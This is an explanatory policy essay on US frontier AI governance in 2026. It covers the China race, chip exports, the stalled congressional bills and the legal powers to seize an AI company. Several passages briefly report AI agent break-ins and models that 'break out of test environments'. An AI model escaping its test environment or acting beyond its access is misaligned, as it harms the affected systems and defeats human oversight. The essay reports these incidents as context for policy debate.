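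Some members of Congress reason the same way. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has said of AI that "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", but that it is too late to undo the discovery and the race is on. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has said that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Westerman's remark is better evidence for the race explanation than Mace's, because he expresses regret about the technology but would continue anyway.

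Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is weaker evidence that rivalry outweighed fear, because Trump may not have felt much fear. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

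If officials sincerely saw a race, they should have been strict about selling China the chips it needs to train models, but their record is mixed. In April 2025, the Commerce Department in effect stopped sales of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The administration reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

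Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July reversal on strategic grounds, arguing that selling China weaker chips would get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A country that relies on Nvidia may put less effort into building a rival to it. But the chips also help Chinese companies train models now, and taking a share of the revenue gives the U.S. government a financial interest in selling more of them.

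In November 2026, the administration tightened its controls on AI chip exports. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports a new rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days later that China could still buy the H200 under license but had ordered few while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

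So the administration has used the race with China more consistently as an argument against rules that would cost American developers money than against chip sales that earn Nvidia money. That suggests commercial interests sometimes come before the race. Officials may still have been sincere, since they disagreed with one another. Bessent, for example, had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions.

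Rivalry can also be a reason to control companies more tightly. A government worried about Chinese spies would want developers to guard their model weights, yet no federal law specifically requires this. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough, or proof that China had combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems, among the events that could move the United States closer to state control. The race argument explains well why officials are reluctant to slow training, but it cannot explain why they have left security to the companies.

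### Talking to the rival

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments began to discuss the dangers of AI while competing over it. After Mythos, officials considered a dialogue on frontier models around the May summit in Beijing. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold one and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government writes "AI".

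Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

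These agreements are evidence against the claim that rivalry makes cooperation impossible, but they don't slow either country's developers. The incident channel helps mostly after something goes wrong, and the military agreement concerns how governments use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models.

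Talks like these are more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt each country would restrain if it trusted the other. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player's promise to cooperate may be insincere even in a stag hunt. In the higher-danger column, a country that plans to race scores −10 if its rival restrains and −25 if its rival races too, so it has a reason to promise restraint it does not intend to show. Promises are more convincing when they come with inspections or a sacrifice, and neither government has yet offered the other either of these on training.

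### Is the fear of a race cultivated?

Companies gain when officials believe that regulation helps China. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost their fair-use rights under copyright law, "the race for AI is effectively over." Copyright has little to do with national survival, but OpenAI made it sound as though it did by invoking the race with China. A company can use the same argument against almost any rule that costs it money.

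Anthropic gains from a different version of the argument. The Cairo Review objects that the company merges two claims, that powerful AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States must keep a decisive advantage over China. Amodei's September 2026 plan combined them, calling for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A person can reasonably believe both claims, but together they may lead officials in Beijing to see American safety standards as another way to keep China out and American laboratories as part of a military project.

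Fear that China will race can be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt example, the United States should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above one in three. If American speeches about dominance convince Beijing that Washington will never stop, China races, and the speeches then appear justified. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested using the American lead to build a system of international oversight, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China.

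It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. The Cairo Review describes China's "AI Plus" policy as a drive to spread AI through industry, services and government, which is a different goal from building the first superintelligence. Still, Chinese developers do compete at the frontier, and at least one, DeepSeek, has long named AGI as its goal. The rivalry is real, but companies and officials may have exaggerated how little room it leaves for rules.

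### The same trap for companies

Rival companies are in much the same position as rival countries. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a company might keep building AI even if it thinks the chance of doom is high. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when the company builds it and only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome.

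The argument depends on how likely the company is to win the race. If it has a one-in-three chance, staying in raises the odds of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But a strong competitor also pushes the others to hurry. If its presence lowered everyone's chance of a good outcome by 7 percentage points, the benefit would disappear. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead helps Anthropic set a good example but "also accelerates the field". The argument also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, which any company can persuade itself is true.

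Anthropic tested how far one company can slow down by itself. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

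The delay probably hurts Anthropic more than it helps the world. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out.

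A rule for all companies would cause a longer delay, but still a shorter one than Amodei hopes for. He has written that an extra "year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the waiting period Amodei proposes. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

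Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposal, with a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027, would gain about a year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that companies could game it. For instance, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and would therefore score worse on ordinary text.

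Many employees have asked the government to help companies out of this trap. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building AI. Companies would struggle to do this themselves, since competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The letter is useful evidence because many of the signatories' jobs and shares depend on the industry.

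### How much does the economy depend on AI?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects investment of about $10.3 trillion in US data centers and related infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on railroads or highways during their booms.

So far, the effect on the wider economy has been much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare today's economy with one that had no data center boom. The buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Rising share prices also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brought the increase to about 0.6%, or about $190 billion a year in an economy of roughly $32 trillion. Unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points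 lower.

This answer comes from one model, and Furman leaves out productivity gains, which he considers "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects on productivity and jobs. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The large economic benefits are therefore still mainly a forecast, as is the catastrophe, but officials have been more willing to act on the promise of growth than on the risk of catastrophe.

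A sudden end to the boom is a more immediate worry than slower growth. In Furman's simulation, losing both the buildout and the stock market gains would roughly reverse their effects, and would do so faster than they built up. Borrowing adds to the danger. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, together invested about $97 billion in 2020, and expects the figure to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Banks and private lenders now carry some of the risk. A president might reasonably fear setting off a crash.

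But the economy is less fragile than this suggests. Furman points out that it was already near full employment when the boom began, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so higher interest rates were holding back housing and other investment. If AI spending fell, the Fed would have room to cut rates.

Slowing frontier research also would not necessarily leave data centers idle. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. After it cuts research, 19% goes to capabilities research and 51% to serving customers. The company might even earn more in the short run, but its stock price could still fall if investors were paying for models it had not yet built.

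The government's own use of AI also makes it reluctant to slow development, but gives it a reason to seek more power over the companies. The Cairo Review expects that if military operations come to rely on frontier models, the government will demand guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's restrictions. The companies, in turn, need the government's help with chips, electricity and building permits. This dependence weakens the developers' control over how their models may be used, but leaves them free to train.

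### Dependence without capture

Economic dependence can produce the same policies as regulatory capture without any lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in a market economy. Officials need companies to invest and hire, because voters blame the government when companies do not. A mayor may therefore avoid a tax that would drive away the town's largest employer, even if its owner has never donated to a campaign or asked for a meeting.

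A dependent official believes that the public would suffer if the industry did. A mayor who favors a large employer to keep it in town, for example, has not been captured if the town really is better off with it. Dependence may explain Britain's lack of a frontier AI law better than capture does, and it has a different remedy. Limits on campaign money would reduce capture but would not reduce a government's fear of a stock market crash.

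The two become harder to separate when companies deliberately make themselves difficult to regulate, for example by spreading data centers across many congressional districts, or when they exaggerate what a slowdown would cost. Officials who rely on the industry's forecasts may then protect it in good faith and still misjudge the tradeoff. They can check those forecasts against Furman's independent estimates. If 0.6% of GDP is about right, slower AI development would have a noticeable economic cost, but one much smaller than the harm many officials say they fear.

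## Why has Congress passed no law on frontier AI?

Many lawmakers have tried to write rules for AI developers, though some others oppose them, possibly because they fear China or an economic slump. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. By early December, Congress had not passed one that governs how companies train or release frontier models.

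A bill usually has to get through a committee, pass both the House and the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If a bill has not completed these steps when a two-year Congress ends, it expires and its sponsors have to start again. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Where the early bills stopped

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body, but they published only an outline. That autumn the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed meetings with executives and researchers. The meetings led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which left committees to write the laws.

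In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have required companies to certify that their riskiest AI systems met federal standards. The full Senate never voted on it. Thune is now majority leader and largely decides which bills the Senate takes up.

Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Their bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), went to committee on December 19, 2024, and that Congress ended 15 days later.

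Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a full bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to let the Energy Department test their most advanced models, and developers could not release a model, even as free weights, without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, the senators were still asking for a vote.

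### The proposals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and covered subjects ranging from school lessons to layoffs. Its most important provision for frontier AI would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private auditor, within a year and every six months after that.

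The draft was vague about what would happen if an auditor found a model dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the model's release. Bullock is less sure, because the draft would punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor but might not require it to act on the auditor's advice.

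Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down to its frontier provisions and proposed them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors. The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework, a registration and an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously.

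The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a verifier judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This test would be hard to apply, because nobody can measure either the benefits or the risk well. It would also let a company argue that a very useful model should be allowed to carry a larger risk of catastrophe.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and defying it could cost $10 million a day. The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way,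 so the government would probably find it harder to repeat the improvised action it took against Anthropic's models in June.

Lawmakers went further after the November elections. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, as stronger still. The draft would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases. It would also let the federal testing center, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

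| Proposal | What the government could block | Who needs approval or an audit | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No clear power of its own; attorneys general could go to court | Large developers, audited by licensed verifiers | First audit within a year, then every six months |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Training, release or internal use, if catastrophe is imminent | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Frameworks and audits after a year; verifiers later |
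| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Developers of advanced models, with outside verifiers | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous releases; AI progress beyond set limits | Frontier developers, tested by government evaluators | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

The delays are long for a technology that changes every few months. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable license. Even if the department issued that license on the day its rules came out, the deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

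When Schiff introduced MONITOR, that Congress had exactly one month left to pass it. MONITOR and the SAFE draft are better understood as opening offers to the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The price of a national standard

Most Republicans who are willing to regulate frontier AI want Congress to preempt state laws in return. They argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Many Democrats and safety groups fear that Congress will replace the state laws with weak federal ones.

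Earlier attempts to block state AI laws help explain their suspicion. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and put almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

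A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California and New York went ahead with theirs. By October 2026, Illinois had also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If anything, the order made preemption more contentious, because Democrats could now see it as a White House project.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years, in exchange for federal audits. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Bullock quotes the House Democrats' AI commission as saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

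It was unclear exactly which state laws the draft would override. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images, besides the frontier safety laws that the draft would replace with federal versions. Bullock thinks courts would find that the draft overrides more than these, because they tend to look at what a state law does rather than how legislators worded it. The draft would also almost certainly override a Texas rule that forbids companies to develop AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, which gave child-safety groups a reason to oppose a bill about catastrophic risks.

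In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to cover only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but it still covered the main state laws on frontier AI. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden a stronger state law, and Trahan had revised FRONTIER to match. Obernolte was still talking to her but had not formally joined the new version. Removing the clause that overrides state laws, which Democrats dislike, also removes the main reason for many Republicans to vote for the bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, still wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

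### Who controls the calendar

A bill can also fail because congressional leaders never schedule a vote on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had taken up a bill on data centers and electricity costs, so its leaders were choosing the AI issues that affect voters' electricity bills.

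The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He said on television that Congress should "not smother American innovation". A majority of members can force a vote through a discharge petition, but Republicans who sign one defy him. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, adds that President Trump had just dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Few Republicans would defy Johnson for a bill that Trump might veto.

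Senators did not expect a vote either. In *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, Stanciuc (2026) relays an Associated Press survey of Congress in mid-September. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the unfinished work, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Scott could think this even if he accepted the danger, because a bill to create a new regulator has to compete for time with deadlines that shut down the government if Congress misses them.

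Rivalry among committees probably plays a part, though there is less evidence for it. Committees guard their authority over particular departments, and lawmakers have proposed different departments to regulate AI. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. Lieu privately suggested that Democrats create a special AI committee if they won the House, which would make sense if the existing committees were obstructing one another.

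The Senate was divided even within the Commerce Committee's subject area. Thune said he was working on an AI bill, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She published her own six-point plan in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the plan contained no legislative text and left the penalties for later. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position had moved faster than the Senate's.

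The parties are therefore divided, though not neatly by whether people fear AI. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards. The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait, since they had little to gain from a compromise in September if they expected to run the committees in January.

Congress has few technical experts of its own. This may make bills slower and worse, and may leave members unable to judge a lobbyist's claims, but it doesn't explain why finished bills are waiting for a vote. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff, in 1995. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writes that he has studied AI for four years and is "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same." Even so, two House members and their staff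 produced a detailed 269-page draft.

### Popular, but not urgent

Most Americans seem to want the kind of law that Congress has not passed. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, and asked them to choose between two policies. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78% chose the policy requiring companies to put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control. The other policy, chosen by 8%, had no such rules and placed all responsibility on people who use AI illegally.

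The wording helped raise support, since few people would choose the option without protection against bioweapons. Support for federal oversight fell to 59% when the institute asked about national security testing alone, and 65% preferred required government review to voluntary review, which 22% chose. The highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed "off switch", came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement. The respondents also came from panels that people choose to join. Still, support would have to be badly overstated for the majority to disappear. Among Republicans, 77% supported mandatory standards.

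Voters also disagree with many Republican leaders about preemption. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does.

Members of Congress consider how strongly voters hold an opinion as well as how many hold it. If 300,000 people vote in a district and their opinions match the poll, about 234,000 favor mandatory standards and 24,000 want no regulation. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, the representative could gain 2,340 votes by backing standards and lose 2,400. These rates are invented, but they show how a small, committed minority can cancel out a majority that cares more about prices or health care. The institute's report does not rank AI against such issues, so we cannot use it to estimate how many votes would change.

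Congress can go for years without passing a measure that most Americans support, as it has with gun control. In April 2013, roughly nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The Senate bill to expand the checks won a majority, with 54 votes, but it needed 60.

Politicians may be starting to expect that AI will decide votes. In the institute's poll, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue. In a December series in Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Moran argued that Republicans who want to win the 2028 presidential election should answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Trahan told Democrats that they can't wait that long.

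### Waiting for a disaster

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told the Associated Press that in Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more careful account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that a major law becomes possible when, at the same time, people notice a problem, experts have already worked out a solution, and politicians see an advantage in acting. Thomas Birkland applied the idea to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or threatens greater harm, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time.

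Such events have broken deadlocks before. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. A drug-safety bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 passed in June 1938. It required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

The closest parallel to AI legislation may be the law on oil spills. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, partly because members could not agree on whether a federal law should override state laws. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to settle that dispute in the states' favor and pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

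The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 tested this theory. Days after OpenAI disclosed the most serious case in July, Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act. It would put the Homeland Security Department in charge of emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). FRONTIER appeared in the same week, but its sponsors had begun work on it before the incident, so it is weaker evidence of a response to the break-ins.

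In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Activity rose again in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. Gold (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a bill to require a shutdown mechanism, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

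None of this had become law by December, but the incidents seemed to change what lawmakers were willing to propose. When Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, helped present the outline of the SAFE AI Act, she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bipartisan bills proposed voluntary standards early in the year, but by the end of it one included emergency orders and limits on AI research.

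The incidents were sudden and suggested worse to come, but they killed nobody and produced no pictures like those of oil-soaked birds. Kingdon's other two conditions were also missing. Lawmakers had not agreed on a solution, and the president and the Speaker saw little advantage in acting. Five months without a law is enough to show that a limited loss of control does not bring one quickly, but it does not prove the theory wrong, because Congress took longer than that to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill.

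### Is it too early for a law?

A lawmaker could accept all the warnings and still prefer to wait, because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger reliably. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the audits in OpenAI's proposal rely on methods nobody has developed yet, and the same objection applies to several of the bills. If Congress requires audits before good tests exist, companies may collect certificates that mean very little but may still reassure the public.

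Congress is also slow to correct its mistakes. In 1986 it gave weaker protection to emails stored on a server for more than 180 days, assuming their owners had abandoned them. The rule was still law decades later, when people kept their email online indefinitely. FRONTIER could repeat this kind of mistake, because it lets officials raise the thresholds of computing power and revenue that bring a developer under the law, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new act of Congress to regulate them.

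Preemption makes a bad early law more harmful, because states could not fill the gaps. Bullock supports federal rules but worries that Congress might pass a framework that is good enough for 2026 and then leave it in place as models become more dangerous. This is a better argument against preemption than against regulation, since Congress could set minimum standards and let states go beyond them.

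The main reply to the case for waiting is that good tests won't appear by themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no private market in independent AI audits exists yet, and proposes that the government do the testing until one develops. That would take money, and CAISI's budget was about $15 million when Trahan's office proposed raising it to $100 million a year. It also takes time to hire experts, who learn to test frontier models partly through practice.

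Waiting also leaves the executive branch to improvise, as it did in June, and evidence of the worst dangers may arrive too late to use. After a bad batch of medicine, regulators can learn from the harm and lawmakers can still pass a new law. They can't count on doing so after an irreversible accident, so supporters of early rules want checks before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that either CAISI or licensed private auditors could carry them out.

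The delays written into the bills strengthen both the case for waiting and the case for acting now. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold during an 18-month delay. A test that Congress wrote into law today would probably be useless by the time it applied. But if Congress waits for a better test before passing a law, the same 18-month delay will begin later, when models are more capable. Congress could avoid much of this problem by creating the regulator now and letting it revise the tests, but members would have to agree on who should hold that power before they know exactly how it will be used.

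## Could a government take over an AI company?

Without a new law, a president who wanted control of an AI company would have to rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Some of these are strong. The government can cut a company off from customers, require it to fill government orders first and, in some circumstances, take possession of a factory. But Congress did not design these powers for companies whose main assets are model weights and the people who know how to improve them.

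### Legal powers and their limits

The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind President Biden's reporting requirement, lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defense and fill them before other orders. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. A company that willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers could face a year in prison.

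The Defense Production Act works best for things a company already sells. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. An AI developer could argue that the government may have its orders for the existing model filled first, but may not demand a different model or the same one without the usual conditions. The act is easier to apply to computing power, because the government could tell a cloud company to serve its projects first.

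The original act also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A separate 1948 law still allows the president to take possession of a company's plant and operate it, with compensation, if the company refuses a priority order for articles or materials that the armed forces need. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an "article" or a data center as a "plant".

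Presidents can't fill gaps in the law on their own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power five years earlier. In a concurrence that became the standard guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Congress has said very little about frontier AI, so a president who seized a laboratory without a statute would have a weak legal basis.

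*Youngstown* limits presidents who act alone, but Congress could authorize a takeover through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Constitution then requires "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Congress can also move fast in a crisis. In September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion in mortgages, less than six weeks after Congress passed the law that allowed it. Both companies were close to failure, so their shareholders had little left to defend. A successful AI company would resist more strongly.

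Other governments face fewer legal obstacles. In April 2025, when the Chinese owner of a British steelworks was planning to close its furnaces, Parliament passed a law in a single Saturday that let ministers direct the steelworks without the state owning any shares in it.

The US government can use export controls to restrict who uses a model, as it did with Fable 5, and purchasing rules to refuse to buy from a company it distrusts. Neither power gives officials the model's weights or a say in how the company trains its next model.

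### What the government would get for its money

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, far more than the United States spends on its military in a year. Borrowing that much at 4% to buy the company would cost the government $70 billion a year in interest, though the government would also own the company's profits.

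If the US government took over an AI company, it could lose many of the employees who make the company valuable. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The government cannot force researchers to stay, because the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude. It could keep the company as a contractor and continue paying market salaries, but some researchers would object to the work. Courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, so the government might have to pay for the value of staff who then leave.

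The weights would lose value too. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to improve on it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If a government had the weights but lost the researchers, rivals would soon overtake its model.

A government would also need computers to run the model. Anthropic depends heavily on computers owned by Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. The Cairo Review suggests that these firms may become "quasi-regulators", so that control over releases depends on developers, cloud companies and government together. Google and Meta have their own data centers, but their AI laboratories are part of much larger businesses, and separating them would take a great deal of work.

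The government also has few people who could run an AI company. It has some expertise in testing models. The Department of War and cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. But checking whether a model does a job is easier than deciding how to train a safer one, and the civilian testers at CAISI have only a small budget.

These problems matter much less if the government wants to stop a training run than if it wants to operate a laboratory. To shut down a data center, officials need a legal order and a way to enforce it, but not the cooperation of researchers. The risk that staff might quit is therefore a good reason not to nationalize a company, but a poor reason not to license or limit its training.

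### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, the US government came the closest it has come to forcing a developer to give up control of its model. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

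These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it.

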